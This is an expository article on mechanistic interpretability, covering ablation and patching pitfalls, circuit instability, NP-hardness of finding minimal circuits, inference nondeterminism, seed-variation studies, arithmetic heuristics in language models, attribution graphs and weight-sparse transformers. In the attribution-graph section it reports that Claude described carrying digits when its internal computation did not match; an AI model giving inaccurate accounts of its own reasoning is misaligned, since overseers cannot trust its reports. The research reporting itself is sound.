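Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 20 on the other half. Mean ablation sets it to its average, 10, a value it never has in normal use. Resampling avoids this by using 0 or 20, but it can still create an impossible combination of activations. If two neurons are always active together and the researcher replaces only one of them, later layers may receive one signal without the other. This never happened during training, so their response may reveal little about how the network normally works.

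Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured GPT-2 small using activations from a real partner sentence, partly because the average used in 2022 doesn't correspond to any input. But corrupting only the 26 circuit heads still left the model with a mixture of two sentences, which may be part of why corrupting every head did less damage.

Geneticists have a similar difficulty with knockouts, experiments that disable a gene. Natural variants usually just adjust a gene's expression, so a knockout can put the organism in a state that natural variation rarely produces. Some people carry rare variants that disable a gene, and Spence and colleagues reported in 2025 that ranking genes by the effects of these variants gives a different order from ranking them by the common variants in association studies. Genes that mainly affect the trait being studied tend to rank higher when disabling variants are used.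 Common variants can also identify genes with many roles, because a variant may change the expression of such a gene in just one tissue.

Both rankings are correct, because blocking a protein completely with a drug is a different change from inheriting slightly more or less of it. In a network, researchers can make changes of any size and see where the behaviour starts to differ. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads from their original values to the corrupted ones, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Making a series of small changes like this takes more runs but no new kind of access, and it can show whether a large effect is an exaggerated version of normal behaviour or appears only after a drastic change.

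### The average effect is an estimate

An ablation's effect can be measured exactly for one input, but its average over a sample of prompts has a sampling error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small and found that an effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean.

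Sampling error is easy to reduce by adding prompts. A program can quickly write 10,000 sentences about people handing each other drinks, and with that many prompts the standard error is only 0.5% of the mean.

Measuring every connection exactly still takes about two runs per connection per prompt. For 30,000 connections and 10,000 prompts, that is 600 million runs, or a week at 1,000 runs a second. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which describe how the output responds to a very small change in an activation. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, the simplest of these estimates varied so much that the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Using more prompts averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct the error from assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change.

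The errors grow when researchers select the strongest connections to form a circuit, because a small change in a score can move a connection across the threshold. To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searching for the circuit again each time. They divided the number of connections two circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, equivalent to two circuits of 25 connections sharing 18. Datasets of freshly generated prompts and paraphrases gave more consistent circuits, at about 0.8.

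Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under bootstrapping is at least 0.8. But their measure gives every connection equal weight, and they acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core and a changing periphery. If so, the low overlap would matter less for a short account of the main mechanism than for a complete one.

*High-Dimensional Statistics*, a 2026 survey of open problems, recommends borrowing other tools from statistics. Researchers would measure how much of the variation in a model's behaviour a circuit explains and correct for the number of parts they test, as geneticists already do with variants.

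### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Changing the method can affect which circuit is found more than changing the data does. Méloux and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, for the circuit that completes a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. One version of their method returned 28 connections and another returned 10, with only about three in common. Yet the two circuits matched the full model almost equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of the prompts.

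Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of instability, which better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data can't identify a single explanation. In earlier work, also from 2025, Méloux and another group of colleagues showed that incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Different subnetworks could reproduce a network's behaviour, several algorithms could fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit different sets of the network's activations.

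For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two lights is on could work in two ways. It could check that at least one light is on and that they aren't both on, or it could accept either "left without right" or "right without left". The two algorithms always give the same answer, so the output can't show which one the network uses. Examining the network's internal signals may not show this either, if some match the steps of one algorithm and some match the steps of the other.

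This ambiguity is often harmless. If two explanations correctly predict every output and intervention result that a user cares about, the user can work with either. The choice matters when their predictions differ, and the obvious response is to test a case where they do. Someone has to think of such a case first, which is harder for new kinds of input.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more serious problem with a popular test. In this test, a researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as noting which of two names came first. A computer then searches for a way to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher tests the translation by swapping the supposed variable between two inputs and checking whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

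Most researchers allow only simple, linear translations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect translation exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. In experiments, they used a neural network as the translator and obtained a score of 100% on the task of choosing the right name, even for language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. A flexible enough translator can supply the missing computation itself.

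In their own experiments, a translator failed on names it had not encountered in training, which suggests that testing on new examples can expose some false matches. Another defence is to keep the translation linear. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable in a non-linear form. But linearity remains an assumption about how networks store information, and linear translators sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did.

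A third option is to count the translator as part of the explanation, so that a two-line algorithm that needs a huge translator counts as a long explanation. Researchers who train simpler classifiers to read information from activations have tried several ways of penalising complexity, including description length. Sutter and colleagues say the debate over these methods was never settled, and they know of no principled way to balance a translator's complexity against its accuracy.

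### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Suppose a researcher has none of these statistical problems. There is one network and one input, every measurement is exact, and the researcher wants to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the right output when all the others are off. Testing one set takes a single run, but a network with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ possible sets.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which is an open question, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or the smallest set to patch, is also NP-hard. Looking for a circuit that is guaranteed to be nearly the smallest doesn't avoid the difficulty. A circuit that must work on every possible input is even harder to find, because just checking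 a candidate may require considering all the inputs.

This obstacle is different from a lack of data. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already argued that understanding a system through its circuits would remain computationally hard even if all practical obstacles disappeared. The difficulty of finding a circuit is also separate from the length of the explanation it provides. The smallest circuit might have six neurons and take a minute to understand, yet be extremely hard to find, while one that is easy to find might be far too long for anyone to read.

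The proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that typical networks are this hard to analyse. Trained networks could have a structure that makes their circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. They also show that some of these problems translate into a standard logic problem, for which existing software often works well in practice. Checking whether a behaviour survives every combination of removals is also feasible for a small group of parts, since twenty parts have only about a million combinations.

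Researchers can also settle for a quasi-minimal circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as one that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher can easily find one by switching off neurons one after another until the output changes, then switching the last one back on. The circuit then works and that neuron is essential to it, but any number of the others may be superfluous.

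A widely used automatic method similarly goes through a network's components and discards each one whose removal has little effect on the behaviour. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, the method discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, because by then the behaviour depends on it. Two researchers who test the same components in different orders can therefore get different circuits that both work.

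## Copying networks exactly and training them again

Anyone who has a network's weights can copy it exactly, so two researchers who find different circuits in it can settle part of their disagreement by testing both circuits on the same network. Such copies help researchers find out how one individual works. Training again with a different seed produces a different network, and doing this repeatedly produces a population in which researchers can look for what similar networks have in common and why they differ.

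### Why identical copies can give different answers

Copying a file of weights is exact, yet two copies of a language model often answer the same question differently. This is partly by design, because the program that runs a model usually picks each fragment of text at random, according to the probabilities that the model gives. If users set the "temperature" to zero, the program always picks the most probable fragment, and the answers should be identical.

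A language model's answers to the same prompt usually aren't identical, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes giving the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 text fragments. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The model predicts each new fragment from the text so far, so answers tend to drift further apart once they differ.

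The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the operations. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds the 0.1 away, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Such a small error changes the network's answer only when two fragments are almost equally probable, but this can easily happen somewhere in an answer of 1,000 fragments.

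The order of addition changes because a server handles users' requests in batches, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. Many programmers had instead blamed graphics processors' parallel calculations, which may finish in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one processor, the results were always identical.

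The company rewrote the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. This makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also affect the answers, and that in models that reason at length, a rounding difference near the beginning can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Repeating a result exactly therefore requires the same hardware and software as well as the same weights.

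For ablation, researchers should therefore run the intact and altered copies under the same conditions. Otherwise they could mistake a rounding difference for the effect of the part they removed, especially if the real effect is tiny. Matching the conditions is easy on their own machines but not on a commercial service shared with other users. Biologists have no similar way to remove the chance differences between organisms with the same DNA.

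Rounding can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another uses them to adjust the weights, and the two programs may do the same arithmetic in different orders and so round differently. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, training collapsed partway through when nobody corrected for this mismatch, but went smoothly when the two programs' results matched exactly.

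### Saphra's case for studying training

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, thinks most of the field concentrates too much on finished networks. In an interview in Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. For neural networks, Saphra replaces evolution with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Studying a finished network may show researchers how it works. Saphra also wants to know why it works that way, which could help predict what it will do.

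Some structures may be vestigial, meaning that they developed early in training and no longer matter. For example, image-recognition networks often develop neurons that respond strongly to just one category, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers prevent these neurons from developing, even though the neurons look essential.

Saphra also thinks that ablating a finished network can mislead. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may be part of the mechanism for French, or it may just interact strongly with the rest of the model. Training history can provide further evidence, because a structure and the ability it supports should appear at about the same time. Saphra describes a language model that developed a particular internal structure and immediately afterwards improved quickly at some difficult grammar.

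The comparison between training and evolution is debatable. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a single training run as the development of one individual. In this account, evolution happens when people copy, modify, deploy or abandon whole trained models. A leftover from early training would then be more like a remnant of an organism's growth than an evolutionary remnant such as a whale's hip bones. Saphra's advice to study training applies in either case.

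### An association study with 270 small networks

Saphra regards the random variation between training runs as useful. If a structure and a behaviour correlate across many runs that differ only in their seeds, they are probably connected. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, including Saphra, used this idea in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) to predict how networks would respond to a kind of input they had never encountered.

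The researchers trained 270 networks, each with between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, to label strings of parentheses true or false. In the training data, every true string, such as (()), had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them correctly. Every false string met neither condition, so a network could label all the training strings correctly by either counting or checking the nesting. To find out which rule each network had learned, the researchers tested it on 1,000 new strings, such as ))((, that had equal numbers but incorrect nesting.

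The researchers varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, pairing each of five sets of starting weights with each of three orderings of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the familiar kinds of string, but they differed greatly on the new ones. Sixty-six always counted, and 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data sometimes shifted the percentage of nesting-rule answers by more than 90 points.

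Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that distinguish the places in a string where closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones so far, which never happens in a correctly nested string. They identified these heads using only familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the new strings according to the nesting rule. But only 68% of the networks that did so had such a head, so other mechanisms must be able to produce this behaviour.

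This closely resembles an association study, with the head as the variant and the rule as the trait. The number of layers and the weight decay can confound the association, as ancestry can, because they can affect both the heads and the rule. Li and colleagues checked how often a prediction ranked a randomly chosen network that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't. Predictions from the training settings alone did so 95% of the time, and predictions from the heads 85%. But when they tested combinations of depth and weight decay that they hadn't used to fit the predictions, accuracy fell to 54% for the settings, barely better than guessing, and to 73% for the heads.

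Unlike geneticists, the researchers had chosen the data, the design and the seeds themselves. They could also intervene on the same networks afterwards, and they forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string. In networks with heads that picked out the badly nested places in the new strings, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected if those heads helped produce it. Other networks had heads that change what they attend to depending on how the string ends, and there the intervention strengthened the rule. Networks with this second type of head tended to follow the nesting rule even though the heads interfered with it.

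That surprising result depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When the researchers classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. About a quarter of the second type had switched to picking out the badly nested places on the new strings, so a label that is correct for familiar inputs can be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

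The effect of an ablation can change in the same way. Forcing the heads to spread their attention had large effects on the new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A part whose removal does no harm in ordinary tests may still matter in an unusual case.

The study also supports Saphra's concern about vestigial structures. Eighteen of the 30 single-layer networks without weight decay labelled the new strings by looking only at the first symbol. They couldn't have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. Many other single-layer networks had also seemed to use it temporarily on the new strings earlier in training. Li and colleagues think the 18 networks had learned to suppress an early circuit on familiar strings but not on new ones. None of the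 single-layer networks with weight decay ended up with the shortcut, which fits this explanation.

In a second experiment, 79 language models with about 19 million weights each learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule uses the sentence's structure to find the main verb's auxiliary and moves it to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Moving the first auxiliary instead produces nonsense. A type of head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary was again associated with the correct rule. Based on the published figures, about 76% of the models with such a head mostly followed the rule, compared with about 40% of those without one. But ablating these heads changed almost nothing, so there is no evidence that they cause the behaviour.

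Li and colleagues argue that such correlations are useful even without a known mechanism, and compare them to the link that genetic studies have found between red hair and tolerance to painkillers. Like a polygenic score, the presence of a certain head can help predict behaviour without explaining it. Li and colleagues also point out that experiments on genes can mislead. Editing a cell's DNA can activate *p53*, a gene that suppresses tumours, and researchers may then unintentionally select cells in which *p53* is defective.

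Sample size is again a problem when researchers compare separately trained networks, because each network is only one data point, as a person is in a genetic study. By the formula for association studies, N ≈ 30/q, a study of 270 networks has about an even chance of detecting a part that explains 11% of the variance between them. Detecting one that explains 0.001% would take 3 million networks. A researcher who tests one hypothesis can use a less strict threshold, but if thousands of small differences determine how networks vary, tracing them will require an enormous number of training runs.

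### What changes with the seed

The networks in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) are more like ordinary language models. The collection has 50 training runs, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had the same design and were trained on the same text, but the seed changed their starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches.

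Models of the same size generally had similar test scores, but their individual answers agreed much less, so two networks with nearly the same score can make different mistakes. Agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a question with four options, where chance agreement is 25%, two models would choose the same option about 62% of the time.

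*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five models of each size gave to the next fragment of text. At first, the models became more alike as they learned how common each fragment was. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though all were improving. Larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they were at the start.

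The models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they agreed less after training than before it. This fits Google DeepMind's impression that networks combine some orderly structure with a long tail of messier rules. If so, an explanation of one network's most common behaviour may apply to similarly trained networks, while much of the tail would need a separate explanation for each network.

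How much the seed matters also depends on what researchers measure. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three versions of a model with 3 billion weights. A special first stage of training raised these averages by 1.7 to 1.9 points, whatever the seed. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher who trained only one pair of models could have concluded either that it helped or that it did harm. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in several benchmark scores among models with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights changed.

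In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned, or further trained, a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. The model reasoned entirely in Greek with all three seeds, but it failed to give an answer in the required form on 3% to 41% of questions, depending on the seed. Accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any change they tried to the data or training method. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. As in human genetics, detecting an effect half as large requires about four times the sample.

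Broad features of a network's organisation seem to be more repeatable. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared the activations of every pair of layers and found almost the same pattern of similarity with three seeds (a correlation of about 0.99). *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how small models responded to different kinds of text and found the same large-scale shape in four training runs. But these maps are much coarser than circuits. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating a circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease as a definitive account of the disease until researchers have found it with several sets of starting weights.

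### Checkpoints as a record of development

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Each run in the PolyPythias collection has 154 checkpoints, from before the first adjustment to the weights to after 143,000 adjustments. Researchers can use them to find out when a circuit appeared, or restart training from any checkpoint with different data, much as biologists restarted bacterial evolution from frozen samples. They could also repeat the original run exactly if they had the original data order, the other numbers the training program had stored, and full control of rounding.

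Checkpoints from different runs show that some events happen at about the same stage of training. Van der Wal and colleagues report that models of all five sizes begin to answer better than chance after about 1,000 steps. Earlier studies found that several known circuits form in such models at about this stage or soon afterwards. Fehlauer and colleagues noticed that models with different seeds start to become more alike again as they develop induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text. They suggest that these heads may also stabilise training.

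Events that happen together may be unconnected, though, and an event that occurs at the same time in every run is hard to study by comparing runs, just as a variant that everyone carries is hard to study by comparing people. Van der Wal and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest intervening during training, for example by preventing a circuit from forming and checking whether a later ability still develops.

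They also used checkpoints to study two runs at the largest model size whose performance suddenly dropped. In these runs, statistics about the weights departed from their usual course long before test scores fell. These statistics had limited use as an early warning, because predicting the final score reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The prediction was also based on only ten runs, and the two failures accounted for much of the variation among the ten.

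### Family trees of models

Many models descend from other models. A fine-tuned model inherits most of its weights from an existing model, while a distilled model learns to imitate an older model's outputs. Developers don't always document this ancestry, and researchers have borrowed methods from evolutionary biology to reconstruct it.

*PhyloLM* (2024) treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene and the possible next fragments of text as versions of that gene. Researchers repeatedly sample one fragment from each model and compare how often the models give the same ones, as biologists compare the frequencies of genetic variants in different populations. The choice of prompts is somewhat arbitrary. *LLM DNA* (2025) instead summarises each model's behaviour as a short list of numbers. In tests on 305 models, this method detected documented and undocumented relationships.

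Comparing models' outputs is like classifying organisms by their visible traits, while comparing their weights is closer to comparing DNA. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains that *PhyloLM* needs only a model's outputs, but its tree has no root, so it doesn't show which model came from which. An earlier method called MoTHer recovers the direction of descent but needs the weights. Comparing weights could still miss distillation, because the new model can inherit its parent's behaviour without any of its weights.

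These family relationships affect how much evidence a repeated finding provides. Ten models fine-tuned from the same parent may all have a circuit because the parent had it, so finding it in all ten is weak evidence that training from scratch would produce it again. Geneticists have a similar problem when they treat relatives as unrelated people. Shared ancestry among models may also save work, since part of an explanation of the parent could apply to its descendants.

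### Few copies of the largest networks

Large populations are easy to produce only when the networks are small:

| Networks | Weights in each | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parenthesis networks of Li and colleagues | 53,000 to 153,000 | 270 |
| Question-forming models of Li and colleagues | 19 million | 79 |
| Models of van der Wal and colleagues | 14 million to 410 million | 10 of each size |
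| Models in *Physics of Language Models* | 1.3 billion | 8 |
| Models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 3 billion | 3 of each version |

Training the parenthesis networks, along with some networks of another design, took about 25 hours on one advanced graphics processor. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at models with 410 million weights because of the cost. They mention that another group trained ten models with 7 billion weights each but didn't release the checkpoints. Developers train the largest commercial models only once or a few times. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints, let alone a second training run.

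Fine-tuning a large model several times costs less than training it several times from scratch, as the Greek experiment shows, but the resulting models all share one parent. Comparing them shows how much the results of the last stage of training can vary, but not what differences another set of starting weights might have produced. Collecting models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that developers choose which models to build for their own research or commercial reasons, so the available models don't represent all those that could exist. It recommends using open collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2 for now, and says a fuller solution will probably require cooperation between institutions.

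Researchers may be able to apply some findings from small networks to larger ones. Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less as networks grow, though not to disappear. They also expect individual attention heads to have less distinct roles, which would make their method harder to use. Small samples are likely to miss unusual outcomes. Two of the ten largest models that van der Wal and colleagues studied had sudden drops in performance. If one run in five fails this way, a developer who trains three models has about an even chance of seeing no failures.

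## How long the explanations are and how many inputs they cover

Schoolchildren learn a short method for adding numbers of any length. They memorise the sums of single digits, work from right to left and carry when a sum reaches ten. Arithmetic is a good test of whether language models have short mechanisms because researchers know what one would look like. Researchers can also test a model on every problem in a limited range, which is impossible for most other tasks.

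### Thousands of rules for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used whole numbers up to 1,000, each of which the model reads as a single token, and kept only the problems it answered correctly. They replaced activations in parts of the model with activations from other problems, and found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation together and neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. This circuit of heads and layers preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gives to the right answer.

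Most of the neurons in those later layers hardly matter. The model still computed the answers when the researchers kept only 200 neurons, about 1.5%, in each of 16 layers and set the rest to their averages.

The important neurons mostly follow simple rules. One responds to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, to particular remainders or to problems with two identical numbers. Each rule raises the right answer's score only slightly. Suppose four rules separately raise the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, even numbers, numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, has its score raised by all four.

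Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their program matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one type, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero.

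The mechanism resembles a polygenic trait, except that researchers can say what most of the contributors do. About 500,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers add up to less than 1,000, so a list of 3,200 rules is roughly 150 times shorter than a table of answers. But the addition method taught in school is far shorter than the list and also works for larger numbers.

The rules are also not enough to predict the model's mistakes. The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more neurons with matching rules, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Predicting an error would therefore require the exact strengths of many neurons' contributions as well as their labels.

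In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested how general these rules are by giving three Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. They found a core of important neurons common to all three forms. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one form but not another, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected the failure more than 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the forms share machinery, but some of these neurons act after the model has worked out the answer, so the copied activations may simply contain the answer. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same rule types in all three forms, so a list of rules for symbols would need many corrections before it described word problems.

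A shorter description may also exist. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence that models work out the units, tens and hundreds separately. They ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activations of the neurons for the units digit with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, changing only the last digit. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of addition problems for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 15% to 34%.

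"Each digit has its own group of neurons" is a short rule, but it describes the model only roughly. The groups included about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer, and the main experiments avoided problems that require carrying, where the digits depend on one another. The rule often predicts what an intervention will do, but thousands of rules about individual neurons come closer to how the model gets a particular answer. The two accounts are compatible, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could belong to the group for the units digit.

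### Attribution graphs for single prompts

For most behaviours, researchers don't know in advance which rules to look for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a more general method, which Lindsey and colleagues used for the experiment on Dallas and Austin. Its result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one answer and their effects on one another. The researchers make it in five steps:

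1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the activations at one layer and predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will add. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical fragment of text.
2. They run the model on one prompt, record the active features and add "error nodes" for everything the transcoder gets wrong. They also record where the attention heads look and hold this fixed.
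3. They calculate the effect of each feature s on each later feature t as aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection on that prompt. With attention fixed, these effects add up to the total input of t.
4. They remove the features and connections with little influence on the answer, and group the remaining features by meaning.
5. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model to check that the graph is right.

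For "36 + 59", the graph has two main paths. One computes the approximate size of the answer, about 92. The other contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, Claude described the method taught in school, including carrying the one, which did not match the graph.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph identified parts that matter but was not accurate enough to predict every intervention.

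Even one prompt can require a long explanation. A complete graph can have millions of connections, and Ameisen and colleagues show how much they lose by shortening it. Their completeness score is roughly the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features still in the graph, as opposed to errors or nodes they have removed. For a prompt that called for an acronym, the scores were:

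| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 12 percentage points, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 4. A few strong influences and many weaker ones would produce this pattern.

The list grows again when it has to cover more prompts. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features that were prominent on these sums in a small 18-layer model, or about one for every three or four sums. A reader wouldn't have to learn each feature separately, because many form neat stripes or grids when plotted against the two numbers, and most of their connections make sense. The theory that models add by a kind of rotation is shorter still and preserves much of a model's performance, but it doesn't fit some important features, such as those for answers beginning with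 particular digits.

The same features can also be useful outside arithmetic problems. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a citation from volume 36 of a journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The feature was also active on a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration to a starting time. Understanding this feature gives researchers part of the explanation for all of these cases, but they still don't know how the model recognises that it needs to add or how it chooses which numbers to use.

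Other behaviours split into more cases as the tools improve. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the next line began, and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the plan.

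The method gives satisfying graphs for about a quarter of prompts. This is a substantial achievement, since a trained researcher can usually work out the overall picture in an hour or two. But the graphs leave out some important steps. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it gave the letter next to the correct answer, 1945. The graph did not show how Claude identified that answer, because that step happened in the attention, which the method holds fixed. When a user disguised a request for harmful software with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes for that text were error nodes.

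Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, reports that researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work, so the successes are unlikely to depend on one company's model. As for length, Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was massive complexity even in simple situations. They think a faithful description would require an overwhelmingly large graph and that their diagrams nearly always leave something out.

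### Networks trained to be easier to explain

If the explanation of an ordinary network is too long, researchers can try training a network with a shorter one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). The short circuits in Gao's case for full reverse engineering come from this work. They trained small language models on Python code. After every adjustment to the weights, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

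The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the task well while every other part stayed at its average value. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

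One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

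Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far, so a higher average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make errors. It did, and it also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The short explanation thus predicted a failure on inputs outside the original task, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a good score on familiar examples.

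Sparse models have shorter circuits, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks ease this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

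The explanations also cover little of what the models do. The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, and they chose them because they looked simple. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The corresponding parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simple account have another 1,217. An account of what these parts do in every piece of code would have to include all of these connections.

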